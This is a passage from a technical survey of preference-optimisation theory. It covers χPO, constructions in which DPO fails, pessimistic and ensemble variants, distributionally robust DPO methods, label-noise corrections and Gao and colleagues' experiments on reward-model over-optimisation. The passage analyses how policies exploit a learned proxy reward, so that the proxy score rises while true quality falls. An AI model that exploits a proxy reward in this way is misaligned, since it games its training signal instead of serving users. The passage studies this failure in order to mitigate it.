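At the optimum, the reward of each response equals the marginal penalty for making it more likely, plus a constant for the prompt. The derivative of f is z + log z, so

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + constant(x)

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, just as it does in DPO. Putting the policy under training into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the loss of chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO:

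L(π) = −E[ log σ( clip( β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻) ) ) ], where φ(z) = z + log z

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and dispreferred responses, and "clip" limits the gap to between −2R and 2R when true rewards lie between 0 and R. The link function φ connects probability ratios to rewards. DPO uses φ(z) = log z and does not clip.

When z is small, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. When z is large, the linear term dominates, so a response's probability grows roughly linearly with its reward rather than exponentially. The ratios average 1 under π₀, so at least one is no greater than 1, and its φ is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for any response. Since z never exceeds φ(z) when z is above 1, the ratio is also at most 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the cap is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11 for χPO and 22,026 for the KL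 penalty.

A fair comparison should let each penalty use its own best β, because the same value does not represent the same strength. Take the version of the rare-response example in which half of the other responses rightly score 0.5. The exact solutions give:

| β | Average gold reward, KL penalty | Average gold reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
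| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | −1.00 | 0.43 |

The combined penalty comes closer to the best possible value of 0.5 and works over a much wider range of β. It delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it, since the gold reward is −0.24 at β = 0.001.

### The bound and its proof

Huang and colleagues' main theorem makes four assumptions. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward between 0 and R. Both responses in every pair come from π₀. The set of policies that training can reach, Π, contains the best policy under the true reward and the combined penalty. Finally, no policy in Π implies a reward gap larger than some number V. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every π* at once, up to constant factors:

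J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^{2R} √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β · C(π*) + V² e^{4R} · log(|Π|/δ) / (β n)

The proof starts from the fact that maximum likelihood makes the implicit reward accurate on π₀'s responses, with a mean squared error ε² that shrinks like 1/n. Huang and colleagues then show that π̂ is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so its learned reward minus its penalty is at least as high as that of π*. The shortfall in true reward of π̂ relative to π* is therefore at most the reward error under π* plus the penalty on π*, plus the reward error under π̂ minus the penalty on π̂.

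Only the terms for π̂ could bring in a badly covered policy. With constants dropped, the transfer inequality bounds them by

√( C(π̂) · ε² ) − (β/2) · C(π̂) ≤ ε² / (2β)

The right-hand side no longer contains the coverage coefficient C(π̂). If π̂ shifts towards responses the data do not cover, its reward error may rise, but the penalty rises faster. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, because the KL divergence can stay near 6 while the coverage coefficient reaches 915.

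In the full bound, the term β · C(π*) accounts for being too cautious, and the last term accounts for trusting the learned reward too much. The best β makes the whole bound proportional to √(C(π*)/n), but choosing it requires knowing C(π*). Without that knowledge, setting β in proportion to 1/√n gives a bound proportional to C(π*)/√n, which is ten times worse when C(π*) is 100.

The theorem describes how the shortfall scales, but it can't be used to calculate how many labels to buy, because the factor e^{2R} is already about 22,000 at R = 5. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which labels become nearly unanimous once the reward gap is large, making the size of the gap hard to estimate. The dependence on V is easier to remove. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound without it for a two-stage method that fits an explicit reward model and then maximises that reward with a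 slightly smoothed chi-squared penalty.

The Bradley–Terry assumption also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When cycles are possible, a natural goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for this goal. They construct two problems in which such a policy exists and the data cover it well, yet any algorithm fails on at least one of them. On average, some rival beats the learned policy at least 53 per cent of the time, however many comparisons the algorithm receives. Confirming that a policy is unbeaten requires information about its rivals, including those that the data cover badly.

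### Why no β rescues DPO

Huang and colleagues also give an example with one prompt and four responses in which χPO succeeds and DPO does not. The learner has n comparisons and considers only two possible rewards, r₁ (the true reward) and r₂.

| Response | Probability under π₀ | r₁ (true) | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

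When n is large, the probability that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data is about 13.5 per cent. The two rewards then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose r₂. No method can reliably find a₁ from such data, since the coverage coefficient of a₁ is 2n. But always choosing a₀ has a coefficient of only 2, so a good method should get a reward close to one half.

Once DPO has settled on r₂, its odds of producing the worthless a₂ instead of a₀ are e^{1/(2β)}/n. These odds reach 1 at β = 1/(2 log n). At that value or below, the policy loses about a quarter of a point or more, even with unlimited data. Below it, DPO also makes both a₀ and a₃ less likely than under π₀, so probability moves from every response in the data to a response that nobody compared. Under χPO with β = 1/√n, the cap on the ratio limits the probability of a₂ to about 1/(2√n).

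A larger β fixes DPO's failure in this version. At β = 1/log n, the odds of a₂ over a₀ fall to 1/√n, and DPO loses only about 1/√n in reward. To show that no β works, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt with the same four response probabilities. On this prompt, both candidate rewards assign log 2/(2 log n) to a₀ and zero to the other responses. This advantage is so small that DPO needs a low β to favour a₀ strongly. For any β of 1/(2 log n) or more, DPO chooses a₀ on this prompt at most two-thirds of the time.

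For any choice of β, DPO now does badly on one of the prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that its average loss is at least 1/16 for smaller β and at least (log 2)/(16 log n) for larger β, where n is the number of comparisons, whereas χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n. Halving a loss proportional to 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, while halving one proportional to 1/log n requires squaring the number, for example from a thousand to a million.

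In the exact solution of the example with 10,000 comparisons, DPO at its best β falls short of always choosing a₀ by 0.013, and χPO with β = 1/√n falls short by 0.0025. With a million comparisons, the shortfalls are 0.006 and 0.00006. The example therefore proves that DPO cannot match χPO's guarantee, but a developer who chose DPO's β well would lose little reward here. The example also depends on the learner breaking a tie the wrong way.

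### Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO

A rival approach keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that encourages the policy to imitate good answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from pessimism. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward, where a reward counts as less of a threat if it fits the labels badly:

max over π, min over r: η · ( E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + L(r)

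L(r) is the usual reward-model loss, and η controls the degree of pessimism. The baseline policy b fixes the zero point of the rewards.

This objective is hard to optimise directly, since every candidate policy needs its own worst reward. If the maximum and the minimum can trade places, the problem becomes much easier. For a fixed reward, the best policy has the familiar exact solution, and its penalised reward is β log Z(x). Substituting DPO's expression for the reward makes log Z cancel, which leaves

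minimise L_DPO(π) − ηβ · E_b[ log π(y | x) ]

If b is the distribution of preferred responses in the data, the second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. This term can differ between policies that have the same DPO loss. In the earlier example of two such policies, its value before weighting is 0.69 for the policy that gives the preferred response half the time and 13.8 for the one that almost never gives it.

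In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) get the same kind of term by changing how the reward is fitted. They add a term to the reward-model loss for the highest penalised reward that any policy could earn, which discourages rewards that look very easy to exploit.

Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the original max–min objective, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n. For each candidate reward, they divide its average error when comparing π* with the baseline by its root-mean-square error on the training pairs. Their coverage measure is the largest of these ratios. It can be small even if π* generates sentences that appear nowhere in the data, and it does not require the training responses to come from π₀. The guarantee also covers prompt shift, and the bound on the shortfall grows by a factor of at most K if no prompt is more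 than K times as common in use as in training.

Cen and colleagues prove their bound only for linear rewards. The bound contains a factor that depends on how far the learned policy's features lie from those of a baseline. If the training pairs never vary in some feature, this factor can grow with the amount of data, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

Liu and colleagues justify exchanging the maximum and minimum with a condition on the class of candidate rewards. The condition holds when the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Classes of linear rewards are convex, but classes of neural networks of a fixed size generally are not. Huang and colleagues object to the exchange and prove that without convexity the practical objective can fail even where the original one succeeds.

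The proof uses the two-prompt example again. When a₁ and a₂ are missing from the data, r₁ and r₂ lead to policies with the same DPO loss and the same fine-tuning loss, so the extra term does not break the tie at any weight. The learner may still choose r₂ and produce a₂. The original objective avoids this mistake because it evaluates each policy under both rewards, and a policy that favours a₂ scores badly under r₁. The practical version would also avoid it if the reward class were convex. The average of r₁ and r₂ would then be available, and it fits the data equally well while assigning a₁ and a₂ a value of one half each, no more than a₀. A policy could gain less by exploiting this average than by exploiting either original reward, so the pessimistic learner would choose it.

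The objection is mathematically correct, but it is uncertain how much it matters in practice. The counterexample allows only two rewards, whereas a large network can probably approximate the average of two functions it can represent, for many such pairs. Chi-squared preference optimisation also makes the demanding assumption that Π contains the exact optimum of its penalised objective.

### When other models wrote the responses

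χPO measures coverage with the ratio π/π₀, which is appropriate only if π₀ generated the training responses. Public datasets often break this assumption. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use an ensemble instead. Their algorithm, PEPO, splits the preference data into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each. It then gives every response a probability proportional to the lowest value in the ensemble:

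π_out(y | x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y | x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x))

The correction ζ_ℓ puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale. It is member ℓ's average log-ratio to π₀ on responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. If one member overrates a response by chance, the others probably will not, so taking the minimum across members removes the error.

Each member trains with the DPO loss plus a shift that makes its estimates more conservative when there are few comparisons. For a response that won w of N comparisons against another, the shift is the drop in log-odds from replacing the win rate w/N with w/(N + 2). The shift is 1.10 for 3 wins out of 4 and 0.02 for 300 out of 400.

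Nobody can compute π_out for whole responses, because normalising it means summing the ensemble's minimum probability over every possible response. Sampling from it is easier, because PEPO can draw a response from one member and accept it with probability equal to the ensemble minimum for that response divided by the member's probability, repeating until it accepts one. This takes more attempts when the members disagree more. In their large experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster version that takes the minimum token by token, but their theorem does not cover this version.

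The theorem gives a single-policy guarantee whose coverage coefficient is measured against the unknown distribution that produced the responses. Unlike the best bound for χPO, it does not require the developer to know that coefficient to set β. It assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a tabular setting, with a finite list of prompts and responses, a separate probability for each response, and no generalisation between them.

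This is a severe restriction for language, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,410 responses of 300 tokens. The theorem also requires 84 ensemble members for 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, although two or three were enough in the experiments to prevent the decline seen with DPO. According to Barla and colleagues, the most important open problem their work raises is to find a DPO-like method that works for general policy classes without knowledge of the data distribution.

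### What changes if the judges have a different reward

Suppose the labelling rule changes between training and use, which all these proofs rule out. Annotators label by a reward r, and users judge by r + s. The shortfall that users experience is then

[ J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ] + E_{π*}[s] − E_{π̂}[s]

The theorems bound only the part in square brackets. PEPO's ensemble does not detect the rest, since every subset reflects the same annotators' preferences.

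Staying near the reference policy limits how much training can worsen the mismatch. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the averages of s under π̂ and π₀ differ by at most √( (C(π̂) − 1) · Var_{π₀}(s) ). If C(π̂) is 2 and s has a standard deviation of 0.5 under π₀, training can make the average mismatch at most 0.5 points worse. But this bound holds for any policy with that coefficient, whatever objective produced it, and it does not protect against faults the reference policy already has.

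The case is less clear-cut when the selection of pairs is skewed but the labelling rule is unchanged. Liu and colleagues allow any distribution of training pairs, provided that the labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data still cover π*. Discarding pairs because of which response won violates the Bradley–Terry condition. The theorems for χPO and PEPO are stricter because they require both responses in each pair to be ordinary draws from a single policy.

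## Theory of robustness to changed annotations

When users and annotators have different reward functions, the learned score is wrong even for responses that the data cover well, so staying close to the data is not enough. Distributionally robust objectives address this by training for the worst case within a chosen set of possible annotations. Their protection depends on what the set contains, and it is weakest when users and annotators prefer opposite responses.

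### The error that more data cannot remove

Let r′ be the reward behind the training labels, r* the reward by which users will judge, and r̂ the reward that training learns. Comparisons leave a free constant for each prompt, so give every reward an average of zero over π₀'s responses to that prompt. Write ‖f‖ for the root-mean-square size of f on π₀'s responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then the triangle inequality give

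E_π[ |r̂ − r*| ] ≤ √C(π) · ‖r̂ − r*‖ ≤ √C(π) · ( ‖r̂ − r′‖ + ‖r′ − r*‖ )

where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient. This is a short derivation from two textbook inequalities, not a published theorem.

The statistical error, ‖r̂ − r′‖, shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, but the label mismatch, ‖r′ − r*‖, does not depend on n. If C(π) is 4, the mismatch is 0.5, and the statistical error is 0.5 with 1,000 comparisons, the bound is 2.0. It falls to 1.1 with 100,000 comparisons and stays above 1.0 however large n is.

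A conservative objective tightens the bound by keeping C(π) small, but it can't bring the bound below the full mismatch because C(π) is never less than 1. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound if annotators and users disagree only about responses that the policy rarely gives. It can come close to the bound if they disagree mainly about a response that was rare before training and is now common.

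Pessimism has the same weakness, because the set of rewards that fit the labels shrinks around r′ rather than r*.

### Two groups and one pair

Suppose annotators in group A prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.9, and those in group B with probability 0.3. If group A supplies 80 per cent of the training labels, response 1 wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If only 20 per cent of users belong to group A, the probability is 0.42. Each group's labelling rule is unchanged, but the combined rule has changed, and the majority now prefers response 2.

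Let the margin m be the implicit reward of response 1 minus that of response 2. With many repeated labels, DPO moves m towards the log-odds of the recorded preference, logit(0.78) = 1.27, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The users' log-odds are −0.32.

Suppose the recorded probability may be wrong by up to d in either direction, and a developer wants the margin with the lowest worst-case loss. For a positive margin, the worst case is a probability of 0.78 − d, so the best margin is logit(0.78 − d). This is 0.75 at d = 0.1 and 0.32 at d = 0.2. Once d reaches 0.28, the range includes 0.5 and the best margin is zero. It stays at zero for larger d, because a negative margin would do badly if the annotators turned out to be right.

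The range includes the users' probability of 0.42 only if d is at least 0.36, and at that value the margin is already zero. A zero margin leaves the odds between the two responses as they were under the reference policy, so being robust to a flip means that the model learns nothing from that pair. The model cannot learn from robustness alone to prefer response 2, as most users do, because that would require information about the users.

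One calculation applies to most of the methods below. The DPO loss on a record with margin m is ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). Since ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, moving probability d from the label the policy favours to the opposite label adds d · |m| to the expected loss, so hedging against wrong labels is equivalent to penalising large margins.

### Sets over whole records

A distributionally robust version of DPO solves

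min over π, max over P in U: E_P[ ℓ(m) ]

where U is a set of distributions around P₀, the distribution of the training records, and m is now the margin of the preferred response over the other. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst P in U. If the users' distribution is in U, their average loss is at most the worst-case loss. If it lies outside, the objective guarantees nothing. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the shifts that the objective covers depend on the kind of set as well as its radius.

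Xu and colleagues let the adversary change the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. In their KLDPO method, U contains every P whose KL divergence from P₀ is at most ρ. On a finite dataset, the worst case gives record i the weight

w_i ∝ exp( ℓ_i / τ )

where a lower temperature τ makes the reweighting stronger. KLDPO computes these weights at each step and then lowers the weighted loss. In the two-group example, the extra weight goes to the 22 per cent of records in which response 2 won. The best margin becomes 1.27/(1 + 1/τ), or 0.63 at τ = 1.

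Reweighting cannot reverse a label, so if each pair has only one label, KLDPO can account for users like group B only by giving more weight to other records that reflect their preferences.

Their other method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its records. This adversary can invent records close to the observed ones. Since the exact problem is intractable, WDPO minimises

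L_DPO(π) + ρ₀ · √( E[ ‖∇_z ℓ(z)‖² ] )

where ∇_z ℓ(z) measures how sharply the loss changes when the record z changes. The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. That suits sampling error, but a difference between annotators and users does not shrink as labels accumulate. For a fixed annotation shift, the theorem does not apply.

Xu and colleagues also prove finite-sample guarantees for both methods. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a normalising term, and that the response pairs vary in every feature direction under every distribution in U. With n comparisons, the learned parameters then approach those of the best worst-case policy at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. It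 is not known whether a better rate is possible.

The constants are also large. For example, the Wasserstein theorem's bound on the squared error falls below 1 only after about 43 billion comparisons when β = 0.1, parameter vectors have length at most 1, the smallest feature variance is 0.01 and the confidence level is 95 per cent.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies KL, Wasserstein and chi-squared sets to a different loss, the squared error between the policy's change in log-probabilities and an observed difference in reward. It draws new responses from the current policy, which addresses response shift, but the rewards can still come from a model trained on the original annotators' preferences.

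Kim and colleagues object that joint sets let the adversary emphasise very unlikely prompts or responses, which makes training too cautious. In the two-group example, moving the label probability from 0.78 to 0.42 requires a KL divergence of 0.30. If the groups disagree this way on a tenth of all pairs, covering the whole shift requires a radius of 0.03. But an adversary with that radius could instead make a prompt that appears once in 1,000 records about sixteen times as common.

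### Trusting the majority instead

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also put a KL set around the data, but their objective chooses the distribution under which the labels are most likely, not least likely. The resulting method, Dr. DPO, minimises

−β′ · log E[ exp( −ℓ / β′ ) ]

which gives each record a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ_i/β′). In their own example, two records have losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and β′ is 0.1. The well-fitted record gets almost all the weight, whereas KLDPO at τ = 0.1 would give almost all of it to the other.

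When a record fits badly, Dr. DPO treats its label as a probable mistake, while KLDPO treats it as a sign of how future users may judge. In the two-group example, Dr. DPO raises the best margin to 1.27/(1 − 1/β′), or 2.53 at β′ = 2. At the default setting of β′ = 1, no finite margin is best, so group B's votes do not restrain the policy. Raising the margin is right if those votes are errors, but wrong if group B will be the majority of users.

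Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the loss on an "ideal" distribution within the KL set is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as data accumulate. By Jensen's inequality, the Dr. DPO loss never exceeds the ordinary DPO loss on the same data and is strictly lower when the individual losses vary. The bound therefore fails for the training distribution, so it cannot hold for every distribution in the set. It can hold for the favourable distribution that the objective selects, but that gives no protection against an unfavourable shift.

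### Total variation and prompt shift

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want models to keep their performance when prompts change. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their robust DPO objective is

min over π, max over P with TV(P, P₀) ≤ ρ: E_P[ ℓ(m) ]

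The motivation is prompt shift, but P here is a distribution over whole records, so the adversary can also favour particular response pairs or labels. The reinforcement-learning stage of their robust RLHF is the only place where the set covers just prompts, because the policy generates the responses itself.

In each minibatch, the algorithm finds the worst weights within distance ρ of equal weighting. The solution moves a total weight of ρ from the records with the lowest losses to the record with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two records with the lowest losses lose all their weight and the one with the highest goes from 0.1 to 0.3, so a single mislabelled record can dominate an update.

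For log-linear policies, Mandal and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within ε of the best worst-case loss on average after about 1/ε² steps, each using about 1/ε² records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The batches must be large because the worst case within a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst case over the whole distribution. Halving ε therefore takes about sixteen times as many records in total.

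### Sets over labels alone

Kim and colleagues restrict the adversary to the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, takes a soft label q for each pair, which is an estimate of the probability that annotators prefer response 1, and solves

min over π: E[ max over p: p · ℓ(m) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−m) ], subject to (p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

The constraint is a chi-squared set, and m is again the margin of response 1 over response 2. The worst-case p differs from q by √(ρ · q(1 − q)), in the direction that goes against the policy's preference, and is clipped at 0 or 1. By the identity above, the robust loss is the DPO loss plus this distance times |m|. For a given |m|, the penalty is largest where annotators are divided and is zero where they are unanimous.

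At ρ = 0.1, the highest value in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best margin in the two-group example falls from 1.27 to 0.61. Any pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 gets a margin of zero. The uncertainty set would include the users' probability of 0.42 only if ρ were at least 0.76.

DPO-PRO's guarantee concerns computation. The worst-case p has a closed form, so DPO-PRO follows an unbiased gradient of the robust loss without an approximation like WDPO's penalty, and adds negligible computation.

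The method needs soft labels, which developers can get by averaging several votes or by using the probabilities from an automated judge or reward model. If a pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the set contains only q, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε when developers want protection in this case. A more fundamental limitation is that q measures disagreement among annotators, not between annotators and users. If professional cooks all prefer the terse recipe, DPO-PRO adds no protection, even if every home cook would choose the other one.

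Two later papers extend the approach beyond pairs and the Bradley–Terry model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the adversary change the ranking of a list of responses. Its robust loss splits exactly into the ordinary ranking loss and a worst-case loss. For log-linear policies and fixed lists, the objective is convex, and a stochastic method reaches accuracy ε in about 1/ε² steps. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) defines the uncertainty set around the preference kernel, which gives the probability that one response beats another, and optimises against the worst kernel in the set.

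### Groups, prompts and labels in turn

If each record identifies the annotator's group, the adversary can change how much each group counts. The algorithm in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) draws a group at random and then a record from it. It multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss, so groups with higher losses gain more influence. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the policy in proportion to the sampled group's weight.

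In the two-group example, a margin of zero again gives the lowest worst-group loss. But if group B preferred response 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, the best margin would be logit(0.7) = 0.85. Group labels therefore allow the model to learn from pairs on which the groups agree.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of change. Their objective is

min over π, max over ω: Σ_g ω_g · max over Q_g: E_{Q_g}[ ℓ ]

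The group weights ω must stay near their training proportions. Within group g, the distribution Q_g can differ from the training data in its prompts and labels, up to a separate radius for each, but the response pairs for each prompt stay fixed.

The adversary may flip up to a fraction ρ of the labels, which turns the loss into ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0). The margin that minimises this loss is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 at ρ = 0.05, and zero once ρ reaches one half. This is the worked example with 0.78 replaced by 1, because Jian and Yang treat each recorded label as certain before the adversary acts. Any positive ρ also removes DPO's incentive to keep widening the gap indefinitely on a single-label pair.

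For prompts, the adversary shifts each prompt's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) by δ, subject to a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ‖². With the best γ, this penalised problem gives the exact worst case under standard regularity conditions. The training algorithm instead fixes γ and searches for δ with a few gradient steps, so it only approximates the robust objective.

With γ fixed and a log-linear policy, the learned parameters approach the best ones at a rate of n_min^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If group A supplies 10,000 labels and group B supplies 100, the rate depends on the 100. The guarantee also takes the groups as given. Jian and Yang formed groups in their experiments by clustering the text of prompts and responses, which may separate topics rather than people who disagree.

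Their label sets also let the adversary choose separately for every pair. This simplifies the mathematics, but it can prepare the policy for a population that could not exist. Suppose that on a second, equally common pair, group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.3 and group B with probability 0.9. For any mixture of the groups, the probabilities of preferring response 1 on the two pairs add up to 1.2, so response 2 cannot win a majority on both. The best margin on each pair is logit(0.6) = 0.41 if the adversary must choose one mixture for both pairs, but zero if it can choose a different mixture for each.

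### Correcting for random label noise

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the set with a specific model of the error. They assume that each label was flipped at random with a known probability ε below one half, and they minimise

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − ε · m / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The correction rewards large margins, whereas the robust methods penalise them. An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), assumes the same flips but minimises ℓ(m) + ε · m. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO loss is a biased estimate of the clean loss.

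For log-linear policies with good feature coverage, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. The theorem assumes bounded parameters. If a pair has only one label and its margin can grow freely, the corrected loss falls without limit.

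Random label flips at a rate below one half move every preference probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so they preserve the majority's choice, whereas a change of population can reverse it. No flip rate can turn the users' 0.42 into the recorded 0.78.

Im and Li (2025) show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that randomly flipping preference labels can do little harm. They treat a language model's internal representations of two kinds of prompt as clusters on a sphere and study training that stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are well separated and the sample is large, models trained with DPO and related losses rank nearly all new pairs correctly even at flip rates fairly close to one half, though at exactly one half the expected error rate is 50 per cent.

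The table gives each method's best margin in the two-group example, where the users' log-odds are −0.32. The settings are not equally strong, so only the directions are comparable.

| Method | Setting | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 1.27 |
| cDPO | ε = 0.1 | 0.96 |
| TPO, labels only | ρ = 0.1 | 0.86 |
| KLDPO | τ = 1 | 0.63 |
| DPO-PRO | ρ = 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | ε = 0.1 | 1.73 |
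| Dr. DPO | β′ = 2 | 2.53 |

None of these margins is negative. Like DPO's loss, these losses all depend on the policy only through the ratio of two recorded responses' probabilities, so protection against changed labels does not prevent the failures that response shift causes under DPO.

### Choosing the set and the cost of caution

To choose a radius, a developer needs to know how far users differ from annotators, and the training data do not contain that information. Statistical theory can suggest a radius for sampling error, but that radius shrinks as the sample size n grows. Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation. A developer can use held-out labels from the same annotators to check whether a setting reduces overfitting, but not to detect disagreement between annotators and users.

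The kind of set matters just as much when the labelling rule is unchanged and only the selection of pairs is skewed. In the earlier example, discarding most of the pairs that the longer summary won reduced their share of the data from 60 to 20 per cent. A KL set over whole records includes the original mixture once its radius reaches 0.38, because the adversary can give more weight to the remaining pairs that the longer summary won. DPO-PRO has no effect here if each pair has one fixed label, and TPO's prompt and label sets leave the distribution of response pairs unchanged.

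A set that is too large also makes the model worse for users who agree with the annotators. In the two-group example, moving from a margin of 1.27 to zero raises the average loss from 0.53 to 0.69 if the population stays the same, and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.69 if the majority flips. Zero is better than 1.27 only if the chance of a flip exceeds about 36 per cent. Even then, a developer who could estimate that chance would do better to choose the margin that minimises expected loss across the two possibilities. At 36 per cent, the expected label probability is 0.65, and a margin of 0.62 gives a lower expected loss than either zero or 1.27.

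Too much caution across a whole dataset can undo much of what training achieves. When Mandal and colleagues widened their total-variation set from 0.2 to 0.4, the average accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on a standard benchmark fell from 72.9 to 61.0 per cent. Ordinary training gave 72.3 per cent.

Collecting a small sample of users' judgments can help more than increasing the radius. One hundred independent judgments of the pair in the example would give an estimate of the users' preference with a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.42 from 0.78. Training on those judgments could teach the model to prefer response 2.

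## Experiments that measure the decline with a simulated annotator

The theory explains why optimising a learned score can make responses worse, but its bounds are too loose to predict when this will happen in a real model. Experiments with a simulated annotator can measure the decline directly.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues established the design in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 as a test set. They then optimised responses against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

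The experiments used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, and reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

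### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The initial policy scores zero. The table uses a and b for the fitted constants because β already stands for the KL penalty. Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
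| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(A caption in the paper gives the first distance, a/(2b), as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 well. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it rises from 5.9 to 10.0 over that range. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. They picked it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it cannot be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

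Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce a peak in the gold reward. If the gold reward and the error were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the expected gold reward would rise half as fast as the proxy and never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to response shift, in which the responses differ from those the proxy was trained on.

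### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b have a large effect. If b falls by a seventh, from a/3 to a/3.5, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 to 148 and the best gold score rises by 41 per cent.

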